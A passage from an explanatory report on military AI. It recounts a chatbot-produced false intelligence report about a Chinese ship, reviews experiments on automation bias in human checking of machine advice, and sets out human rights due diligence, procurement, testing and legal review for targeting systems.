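In the second case, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a general-purpose chatbot to analyse the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The resulting intelligence report stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report had circulated across the US military, which quickly made plans to intercept the ship.

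CNN's sources, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), said that armed troops were preparing to board the ship and that military planes were in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the planned boarding. They found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI, and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

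CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. CENTCOM did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story therefore depends on anonymous sources, though there were at least four.

People found the error in the ship report and stopped the operation before anyone was hurt, which could count as a success for human oversight. They found it by asking where the claim had come from, which nobody seems to have done for the listing in Minab. But several people, starting with the analyst, had already let the report through, and the error was caught only at the last available check. No one can know how many similar reports passed without anyone looking closely.

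The false ship report was also easier to catch than the error about the school. Troops need time to reach a vessel and prepare to board it, and officials can still ask questions in the meantime. A claim that China is shipping nuclear components through a war zone is also extraordinary enough to attract senior officials' attention, whereas the Minab site was one of about 1,000 targets that day and looked routine. If reviewers tend to examine whatever seems unusual, they are most likely to miss errors that look routine in a long list.

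The report's format may help explain why so many people believed it. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a Substack post and a weak source, says that the analyst used AI a second time to put the chatbot's conclusion into the format of a standard intelligence report. Officers are used to treating documents in that format as vetted. If this is right, AI produced both the mistake and the professional appearance that made it credible. Either way, readers elsewhere in the military evidently didn't know at first that a chatbot was involved. Israeli commanders reportedly had the same problem with reports that didn't distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human source's.

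One remedy that would take little effort is to label AI-assisted claims and require a second analyst to read the original document before the report goes out. Someone who knew about cargo could have checked a manifest without understanding language models. But such rules only work if every command follows them, because forces preparing to act may rely on a report written in another command. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* relays CNN's finding that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards. The Pentagon's January strategy aims to give AI models to all three million of its civilian and military staff. Most of them will never work with a targeting system, but any of them might write something that somebody else acts on.

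## What do experiments show about people checking machine advice?

Several people passed on the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship before anyone questioned it. Automation bias like this takes two forms. People make *errors of commission* when they act on wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a taxi dispatcher's house because the software labelled it a command post. They make *errors of omission* when they miss something the system didn't flag. If the software marks vehicles but not people, a reviewer who relies on it may not notice a family in the courtyard.

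People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, which is known as algorithm aversion. This can be just as deadly, since a reviewer who distrusts the software may go ahead with a strike after the system has correctly detected a family moving back in. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't prove that oversight is good. Good reviewers reject wrong advice much more often than right advice, and many experiments don't measure this difference.

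### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. Each participant took part in 12 simulated drone missions. On each mission, eight aerial pictures appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could make mistakes, but nobody told the participants that its answers were random.

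When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and the online group in 67.3 per cent. Both groups reversed their firing decisions about as often. In those rounds, the students' accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, and the online group's fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. Accuracy can fall this far because someone who is right 65 per cent of the time, and who always gives in when a random adviser disagrees, ends up right in only 35 per cent of the rounds with disagreement.

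The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. Online, participants changed their minds in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that answered in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanlike robot. The robot's agreement raised participants' confidence by about 16 points, although it gave them no information. More reassuringly, participants were less willing to change their minds when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies.

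The participants had no evidence to consult, because the symbol had disappeared and nobody told them whether their earlier answers were right. The online group also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which gave them a good reason to switch. The experiment therefore shows that people will credit a machine with competence it hasn't demonstrated, but not that they ignore contrary evidence in front of them. Still, a reviewer who sees only a score based on phone records, as some Israeli officers reportedly did, is in much the same position as these participants.

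### Advice that people can check

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an older and much larger experiment, conducted in 2022 with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described its source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

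Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed an estimated 20 per cent of their answers. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people who knew somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A short course on AI might therefore make some novices trust AI advice more. But the differences are modest, and the study compares different people instead of following the same people as they learn. The figures also include changes from wrong to right, so they measure how much people rely on advice, not how often it misleads them.

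Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured the errors directly. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

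The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent, but the totals include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as background in AI.

Military training may explain the gap, but so may skill at the task. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, though five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Timing may also have contributed, because the cadets took the test three years later, when more people had seen AI make mistakes.

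Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in 44 to 45 per cent of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high. The paper describes an analysis of rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the analysis includes about twice as many rounds as expected. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

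*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 2024) describes a shooting task given to 81 Australian officer cadets. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or with a harmless object such as a camera. Some clips carried labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong. The cadets could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

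Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions, though a sample of 81 could easily be too small to detect a modest effect. But in one series of clips, the cadets made the correct decision much less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, so there were many errors that accurate labels could have prevented but apparently didn't.

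Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and they think this may have led some cadets to ignore the labels. The warning can't be the whole explanation, because Holbrook and colleagues' robot gave a similar one and still changed most people's minds. A more likely reason is that the cadets could see the stranger's hands for themselves. These experiments suggest that people resist wrong advice much better when they can check it quickly, which supports the demand for independent evidence in a target file.

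### Strikes proposed by people and by software

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, comes closest to real targeting work. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military decision-support system and used it in two experiments. 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

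*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm, and more detailed information closed it. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky's complaint that lawyers and ethicists often assume this bias without testing for it is fair, but he also warns against reading too much into one study.

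The comparison shows that these participants didn't favour the machine over a human source, but not whether they would catch a bad recommendation from either one. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff approve 90 per cent of the strikes proposed by people and 80 per cent of those proposed by software. These staff show algorithm aversion, but they could still approve most of the software's mistakes. Similarly, detailed information made people more willing to accept the system's advice, which is good only if the advice was sound.

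The results seem to conflict with Israeli officers' accounts of 20-second reviews in Gaza, but both could be accurate, because people in a survey experiment don't have a commander shouting for more targets or a general order to accept the software's list.

Other recent military studies deal more with attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at two US war colleges in October 2023 about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethics, participants often doubted a robot's moral judgement. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those who followed its advice gave reasons of their own, such as saving more lives. These reasons are weak evidence that the robot didn't influence them, because people often don't notice what changed their minds.

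### Advice from language models

The most relevant evidence on professionals who take advice from language models comes from medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model for diagnosis showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. Their professional training in diagnosis did not protect them from this bias.

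Well-written text may be part of the problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software for security flaws, cites recent work in which fluent AI assistance left people feeling that they understood a subject well when they had learned the least. A clear summary of a target file could have the same effect on an officer.

AI can also make people surer of a judgement without changing it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied trainee radiologists who read breast X-rays and then saw an AI system's output. Some changed their classification because they noticed a finding they had overlooked, others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. In targeting, a reviewer could become more certain in the same way when a second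 system gives the same answer as the first, even if both use the same faulty data.

### Do people with AI do better than either alone?

A reviewer who catches some of a system's errors may also overrule it when it is right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) measures the net effect by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together.

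Vaccaro and colleagues express each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse, by 0.23, than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, that shortfall was 0.27.

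The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design for both, illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
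|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If this is right, a reviewer who can't assess a target without the software will struggle to tell when it is wrong. This risk may have grown since 2023, because AI now outperforms people at many more tasks.

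These results don't show that an army would do better without reviewers. The experiments mostly used questions with known answers, but a proportionality judgement has no known answer. An average score also gives every error equal weight, whereas a reviewer who wrongly rejects ten military targets and stops one strike on a school may have done the job well.

### What reduces the bias

One tested remedy for over-reliance is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it forces people to think the problem through. *Trusting the Tool* reports that such measures reduce over-reliance, and Holbrook and colleagues cite a successful test in which people planned healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants also decided first, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. A first answer seems to help less when people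 have nothing to support it.

Having reviewers decide before they see the advice is also harder in targeting than in a laboratory, because the nomination is itself advice. A reviewer who opens a file on a house already knows that the software flagged it. An army could hide the score and the summary until the reviewer has examined the raw evidence, or mix in files on houses that the software didn't nominate.

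Explanations of AI advice have a poor record, although people often recommend them. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, they made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can check an explanation that cites "heavy radio traffic" and links to the recordings, whereas a list of the 12 factors behind a score may only make the score look more scientific.

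Displaying the AI's confidence also made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Information about testing may work better with some users. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. This information made little difference to the comparable civilians. A general warning that the system makes mistakes is less useful, because it doesn't help users find them.

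Training is promising but hard to judge from these studies. Kahn and colleagues can't show that West Point's teaching caused the cadets' better results, because they didn't randomly assign anyone to receive it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends helping users form accurate expectations of a system. A sensible way to do that would be to show reviewers the system's actual mistakes.

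Lower workload probably helps too. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had both less time and more hidden features, and they always came last, so the effect of time pressure can't be separated from that of difficulty or tiredness.

Some indirect evidence supports planting known errors among the real recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Planted errors would remind reviewers that mistakes happen and let an army measure how many they catch. The army could plant only a limited number. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on emergency medical decisions, made a quarter of its recommendations wrong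 and raises the concern that more would lead participants to distrust the system. The army would also have to ensure that nobody attacked a planted target.

Another option is to divide the work so that software does only the parts it does better than people. Vaccaro and colleagues found just three experiments that tested this. The average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on.

### From volunteers to trained staff

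Many experiments on reliance use lay volunteers recruited online. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such studies, describes this as a serious limitation and reports that about a third of the studies it examined used simulated AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant made no significant difference, which gives some reason to think that the broad findings apply to professionals. But the West Point results suggest that the size of the bias can differ a lot between groups, and those cadets had not yet served as officers.

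Working conditions probably matter more. Wrong advice was common in these experiments. The robot disagreed at random with people who were usually right, so most of its disagreements were wrong. About half of the aircraft recommendations were also wrong. If only one nomination in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who handles 60 a day will see an error about once every two days. After dozens of correct nominations, the reviewer may have come to see checking as a waste of time. Experiments with frequent errors could therefore make people look more alert than they would be with a reliable system.

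Tired people can also become worse judges of their own work. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested how well people detected undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert. Fatigue made participants more confident in their false alarms, which suggests that a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign of accuracy at the end of a long shift.

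The biggest remaining gap in the evidence concerns errors of omission, where people miss a danger that the system didn't mention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of these errors from aviation and monitoring tasks with older automated systems, but none of the aircraft, drone or shooting experiments above tested for them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't do so, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice. A targeting reviewer faces this problem whenever a file leaves out a school or a family next to the target.

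Field evidence shows how an organisation can make the problem worse. In two incidents during the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe failures in the system's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. These combined with human mistakes and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crews did not have the free choice between the machine and their own judgement that participants in most of these experiments had. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that direct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. They propose experiments on whole teams, which could test whether a reviewer who resists bad advice when working alone still does so in a unit that routinely accepts the system's advice.

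## How would human rights due diligence be applied to a military AI system?

Before a reviewer opens a file on a suspected command post, other people have chosen the software's training data, set the score at which it flags a building as a possible target, and decided how many files each reviewer gets in a day. Human rights due diligence is a way to find problems with these choices while someone can still change them.

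### The process in the UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) apply to every company, whatever its size or industry, but create no new legal obligations. A company that follows them first identifies and assesses how it might harm people's rights, whether through its own activities or its business relationships. It then acts on its findings, which includes making someone responsible for each problem and setting aside money to fix it. It tracks whether the fix works, partly by asking the people affected, and communicates what it has done. If it has caused or contributed to harm, it should also help provide a remedy, such as compensation or an apology.

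Most companies already assess risks, but mainly risks to themselves. A supplier of targeting software might worry about losing a contract or facing a lawsuit. Under the Guiding Principles, it should also consider the family living next to the target, even if a mistaken strike on their village would have no consequences for the supplier. It should start assessing these risks before it signs a contract, and reassess them before major changes, when tensions rise and at regular intervals.

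A company that can't deal with every problem at once should start with the most severe. Severity depends on *scale* (how grave the harm is), *scope* (how many people it affects) and how reversible it is. The supplier should normally deal with false nominations before the collection of two million people's phone records. The collection affects far more people, but the army can stop it and delete the records. A false nomination may affect only one household, but if it leads to a strike, any deaths are irreversible. Likelihood isn't one of the three criteria, so the supplier shouldn't dismiss a lethal error just because it is rare.

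What a company should do about a harm also depends on how it is involved. The examples in this table are invented.

| The company's involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | It secretly collects people's phone records to train its model | Stop, and provide a remedy |
| It contributes to the harm | It knows that its model confuses taxi dispatchers with headquarters but sells it without a warning, and the army bombs a dispatcher | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce any remaining harm, and help to provide a remedy |
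| It is directly linked to the harm through a customer | The army ignores the instructions and bombs houses on the score alone | Use its influence over the army, or try to gain some, and if that fails consider ending the relationship |

A company that is only directly linked to a harm doesn't have to provide a remedy, so suppliers have a reason to describe themselves that way. But their involvement can change. If the supplier reads credible reports that the army is bombing houses based on the score alone, and then sends an update that produces nominations faster, it has probably begun to contribute to the harm.

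### Heightened due diligence in conflict

The Guiding Principles call on a company to do more due diligence where the risk is higher, but they don't describe a separate process for war. *Business, human rights and conflict-affected regions* (2020), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, explains what this involves in a conflict. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the Working Group have since produced a guide to heightened due diligence.

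Companies should begin heightened due diligence before fighting starts. The Working Group's warning signs include emergency laws, hate speech against particular groups, the expulsion of aid organisations and the stockpiling of weapons. Heightened due diligence is also needed where courts are weak, security forces are not under civilian control, or past atrocities have gone unpunished.

The company then adds an analysis of the conflict to its human rights assessment. It identifies the causes of the tension, the events that could set off violence, and the main actors, including their motives and capacity to do harm. It also works out how its own product could make the conflict worse. Suppose an army drawn mostly from one ethnic group wants to score people using phone data from a region where another group lives. An ordinary assessment would probably cover privacy and discrimination. In a conflict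 analysis, the company would also ask whether mistaken strikes based on those scores would drive more people in the region to join armed groups.

This can change the company's priorities. The UN Working Group gives the example of an employee's religion, which might be minor in most workplaces but urgent where religious divisions fuel the fighting. Companies should first deal with problems that are serious for both human rights and the conflict. They should then deal with problems likely to drive conflict before other human rights problems, because conflict usually does more harm to more people.

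Some of this guidance fits arms suppliers poorly because its examples mostly involve things like land, minerals and security guards. In its advice on armed groups, the Working Group tells companies to avoid any activity that people might see as supporting one side. A company that sells targeting software to an army can't follow that advice, but it can still do the analysis.

Consultation is also difficult. Companies should talk to the people their activities may affect, but neither a supplier nor an army can ask residents across the front line whether the house next door is a command post. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that can't consult people directly should consider alternatives such as independent experts and local human rights defenders. Refugees, doctors and telephone engineers from the area could explain that several families share one phone, or that taxi firms operate from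 private homes. Such details improve the system's design, but the people consulted can't say who will be in a particular house on a given day, so consultation can't verify a target. The company also has to protect the people it consults, because either side might treat them as informers.

### The state's own duty

In international law, "due diligence" also means a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by others. Under human rights law, a state must protect people within its territory or jurisdiction from abuse by private parties, including companies. It breaches this duty if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse, but it isn't automatically responsible for what a company does.

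The Geneva Conventions add a duty to "respect and ensure respect" for their rules. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) reports that the British government takes this duty to cover everyone within its jurisdiction, which would include AI developers, but not other states. The International Court of Justice has endorsed a broader reading, under which states must also act against violations by other states.

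A supplier's due diligence doesn't replace the state's own compliance with the law. When an air force bombs a house, it acts as part of the state, and the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to it directly. The ministry can't excuse an unlawful strike by showing that it bought the software from a conscientious company. The company can't rely on the ministry's lawyers either, because its responsibility under the Guiding Principles exists whether or not the state meets its own obligations.

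Humanitarian law largely covers whether a particular strike is lawful. The Guiding Principles add no rival test, since under them companies should simply respect humanitarian law in armed conflict. But the law leaves a gap at the design stage. Sari and Evans find almost no international rules that oblige private companies to design only AI systems that armies can use lawfully. The UN Working Group takes a broader view and writes that humanitarian law binds any business whose activities are closely linked to an armed conflict. Even on that view, a start-up that builds a targeting product in peacetime with investors' money has few duties under humanitarian law.

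This gap matters more as private investors fund more of the development. Sari and Evans cite a report that British defence technology start-ups raised €243 million in the first seven months of 2025. If one of these start-ups builds a system with a serious legal flaw, the ministry may have to choose between an expensive redesign and the risk of breaking the law.

### A ministry buys a targeting system

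Suppose a country is at peace but worried about a neighbour, and its defence ministry wants software that flags buildings as possible command posts. A company offers software that it trained on radio intercepts, phone locations and satellite images from another war. It scores each building, and an analyst checks those with high scores.

Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in the SIPRI report *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, want the buyer to first ask whether it needs the system and whether something without AI would do. If the ministry's reviewers already have as many files as they can check properly, it shouldn't buy software that adds another 1,000 a day unless it plans to hire more reviewers. Officials should work this out before they start working closely with the supplier, since Goussac and Boulanin warn that close collaboration can let industry shape what the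 military thinks it needs.

*Business And Human Rights In The Defense Sector* (Drimmer, 2026) recommends that suppliers look into the customer's human rights record and policies, where it will use the product and the risk that it will pass the product on. The company would find some of this information in UN investigations, court judgments and the army's own targeting rules. It should refuse the sale if there is credible evidence that the army deliberately attacks civilians, or if the ministry won't say what the software is for.

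The ministry's lawyers and data scientists ask where the training data came from, whether the company had a right to use it, and what the labels mean. "Command post" might mean a building that investigators later confirmed was one, or just a building that somebody bombed. The company should produce a record of its sources, dates and labelling rules, along with a random sample of the raw data for the ministry to check. The ministry should reject the product if the labels count civilian offices as military, as the Lavender training data reportedly did with civil defence workers. If the company obtained any of the data unlawfully, it would have to retrain the model without that data, because deleting the files doesn't remove what the model learned from them. The company, in turn, asks what data the army will feed into the system.

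*Design.* The analysts who will use the system ask whether they can see the evidence behind a score, how old it is and what evidence contradicts it. The best way to find out is a trial in which they work through realistic files, some of which contain errors. Sari and Evans discuss a fictional case from a British defence toolkit in which software recommends an urgent strike using flawed data on civilian movements and doesn't show how uncertain the recommendation is. They conclude that the commander who relied on it almost certainly broke the law. A commander could recheck everything by hand, but would then lose most of the speed that justified buying the system. The ministry should therefore reject a design that hides the evidence, or that lets a nomination go forward when nobody has checked the intelligence recently.

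Someone also has to choose the score at which the software nominates a building. Sari and Evans note that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. If the ministry keeps the default setting, an engineer at the company has made that choice. A named officer should set the number after taking legal advice, and record the reasons.

*Testing.* Testers independent of the supplier need to find out how often the software is wrong, and about which buildings. An overall accuracy figure is a poor guide to errors on schools if the test included few of them. Suppose testers show the software 30 schools and it nominates none. If its true error rate for schools were 10 per cent, it would still get all 30 right about 4 per cent of the time, so the test can't confidently rule out a rate of nearly 10 per cent. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent with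 similar confidence, testers would need about 300 schools with no errors.

The test buildings also have to resemble those in the likely war zone. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. Testers should include jammed signals and deliberate deception, and test the software together with its reviewers. The ministry should set the pass mark before anyone has a reason to lower it, and refuse to deploy the system if it fails or if the supplier won't allow independent tests. Testing takes expertise that many ministries lack. In November 2025, the UK began piloting the AI Model Arena, a common platform for comparing models against defence benchmarks. Goussac and Boulanin also suggest using outside evaluators the ministry trusts.

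*Contract.* Both sides have the most influence before they sign. The ministry's lawyers ask what the supplier must disclose, who can inspect the system, who pays to fix a fault and who approves changes. The contract needs to include the answers and name the people responsible. In 2022, a US defence department plan called for standard AI contract terms on independent testing, performance monitoring and what happens when a system can't meet the department's ethical principles.

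Suppliers may refuse to disclose details to protect trade secrets. That justifies limiting who sees the model, but not exempting it from inspection. A contract can give access to independent testers with security clearance, and if the supplier still refuses, the ministry shouldn't sign it.

The company should ask for limits on use and resale, prompt reports of suspected civilian harm, and a right to withhold updates if the army keeps breaking the terms. A ministry will be reluctant to let a supplier switch off a military system in the middle of a war, with some reason, since the same software might be warning troops about hospitals. A workable compromise would let the company withhold features that speed up target nominations while it continues to fix faults that endanger civilians. If the ministry rejects all limits on use and all forms of reporting, the company should refuse the contract,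 because it would have no influence once the software was in use.

Once the system is deployed, the ministry checks whether the army uses it as tested and whether the results match those of the tests. It should look at how long reviewers spend on each file, how often they reject one, and what investigators find after strikes. Suppose the tests showed that 2 per cent of nominations were wrong, but investigators find 12 errors among the first 200 they check. At the tested rate, the chance of finding 12 or more would be less than one in 1,000, so the army should suspend the system and find out what has changed. It should also suspend the system if troops start using it on people when the tests covered only buildings.

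The supplier may see none of this, because it often has no access to classified military networks. Drimmer's list of ways to monitor a product after a sale includes talking to the customer, following the media and other open sources, visiting sites where possible, and taking complaints. These methods can reveal a pattern, such as repeated strikes on homes, but rarely whether the software nominated a particular house. The contract can help by requiring the army to keep logs and show them to an independent auditor, who tells the supplier about faults without revealing targets. A supplier that knows it won't be able to monitor the system after the sale has to be stricter beforehand, and it shouldn't sell if its decision depends on that monitoring.

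People harmed by a strike need a way to complain without knowing which software was involved. The Guiding Principles list barriers to complaining such as language, cost, distance and fear of reprisal, all of which are worse in a war. A family in enemy territory is unlikely to write to the defence ministry that bombed it, so the ministry would need to accept complaints through an independent intermediary. Those complaints would also help the ministry find errors.

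Public reporting is probably the step that secrecy damages most. The Guiding Principles call on companies to publish enough information for others to judge their response, while protecting the people affected and legitimate commercial secrets. A ministry has good reason not to publish exactly which signals trigger a nomination, because an enemy could use that information to hide or to make a civilian building look like a target. It could still publish how it tested the system, what kinds of data it uses and how many complaints it has upheld. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military domain* (2026) calls on states to stop using national security as a blanket justification for avoiding regulation. It also calls on companies to adopt policies stating what personal data they may process for military purposes, on what legal basis and with what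 oversight.

Before installing an update, testers ask what the company changed and whether the software now makes different mistakes. They need a list of changes and the results of running the old and new versions on the same cases. The ministry should refuse an update that it can't reverse, or one that adds a new target type or data source without a fresh review.

*Withdrawal.* The army should retire the system if it has a dangerous fault that the company can't fix, or if units keep breaking the limits on its use. The UN Working Group advises companies to plan their exit early and assess whom it would hurt. If a supplier leaves without notice, the army might lose its only tool for tracking civilians. Arguello (2026), in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, warns that buying military AI from abroad can make states dependent, and lists secure decommissioning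 as a matter to consider. The ministry should ask whether its analysts can still work without the software, and the company should account for every copy of the model and the data. Nobody should delete the logs while an investigation into a strike is open.

### Legal reviews and military testing

The ministry may also have to carry out a legal review. Under article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The lawyers can reject a weapon or attach conditions, such as banning its use in towns.

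But article 36 may not cover the ministry's software. Sari and Evans argue, in the context of the rule on precautions, that a system that only feeds into a commander's decision is neither a means nor a method of attack. It might become a method if other units struck the system's targets without any further decision by a person. Article 36 refers to "warfare", which is arguably broader than "attack", so a state could still decide that it includes decision support. A cautious ministry would do the review anyway, since nothing in the article prevents it.

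Article 36 binds only states that have joined the Protocol, and it doesn't cover what a company develops independently of government. It also concerns the use of a weapon, so a state can build and keep one that it could never lawfully use.

Military testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) checks whether a system works. With conventional hardware, the same conditions produce the same result, so testers can predict performance confidently. Goussac and Boulanin explain that engineers struggle to verify machine-learning systems this way and have to rely on simulations and trials, which reveal only some of the possible failures. When the software fails, its opacity can make the cause hard to find.

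| | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights due diligence | Abusive customers, unlawfully collected data, harm that people report after deployment | Technical faults that nobody tests for, and problems that a company has a financial reason to ignore |
| Legal review | Uses that the law forbids, unclear definitions of a target, missing limits on use | Software that the state doesn't count as a means or method of warfare, and changes after approval |
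| Testing and evaluation | Error rates, weak performance in certain conditions, reviewers who can't spot mistakes | Wrong legal definitions, lawful-looking systems used for unlawful ends, conditions missing from the tests |

Gaza and Minab show why a ministry needs all three. New tests could have measured Lavender's error rate at the lower threshold, but a lawyer would have been more likely than a tester to object to counting civilian Hamas employees as correct results. Neither check would have addressed the policy of bombing junior suspects at home, but a supplier or ministry that examined the intended use might have refused to go ahead. In the Minab case, tests would have had to cover the target database and the commanders' ability to bypass its warnings.

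The three processes also depend on one another. Without test results, lawyers can't judge whether an army can direct a system at military targets, and a supplier's risk assessment is mostly guesswork. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, so neither legal reviews nor decisions in the field rest on adequate information.

### When the software keeps changing

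Traditional procurement is designed for finished products. The US Air Force's F-35 programme began in the mid-1990s and delivered its first aircraft in 2011, which left plenty of time for reviews. AI suppliers work in weeks or months, and some sell AI as a service that they update continuously through a cloud platform. If the company in the example updates its model every two weeks and a full test takes ten working days, one team would spend all 260 working days of the year testing that product.

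Governments are speeding up their purchases in response. Under a British procurement model from 2024, digital programmes should take no more than three years. The ministry delivers a basic version quickly and improves it in use, but Goussac and Boulanin find no explanation in the model of how its commitment to responsible AI fits in. Ukraine has gone further, with an online marketplace where military units can choose from more than 1,000 products and buy them directly. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, though few details are public.

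Frequent updates make legal review difficult because article 36 applies to "new" weapons without defining the term. If every update counts as new, lawyers can't keep up, but if none does, the system in use may no longer be the one they approved. The Guiding Principles have a similar weakness because they call for a fresh assessment before "major" changes but let the company decide which changes are major.

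Freezing the software isn't safe either. In Ukraine, an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy adapts, and a model that still relies on last year's radio patterns may nominate more civilian buildings as targets. But Human Rights Watch insists that armies must not find out how a system behaves by testing it on real people in battle. Withdrawing a faulty version doesn't help the people it has already harmed.

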